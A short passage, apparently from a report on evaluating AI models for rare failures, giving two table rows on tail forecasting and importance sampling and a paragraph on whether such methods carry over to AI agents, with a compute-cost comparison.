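| Tail forecasting with a missing kind of input (Schwarzer and Niekum) | Written answers and a simulated grid world | No |
| Importance sampling over outputs (Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues) | Written answers | No |

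The rule of three and the formula for effective sample size are mathematical results, so they apply to agents whenever their assumptions hold. Tail forecasting could work for agents in principle, but without token probabilities the tester has to estimate each request's risk by running the request many times. Running each of 1,000 requests 100 times, at ten minutes per run, would take one computer almost two years. In that time, it could instead run 300 different tests in each of more than 300 strata.
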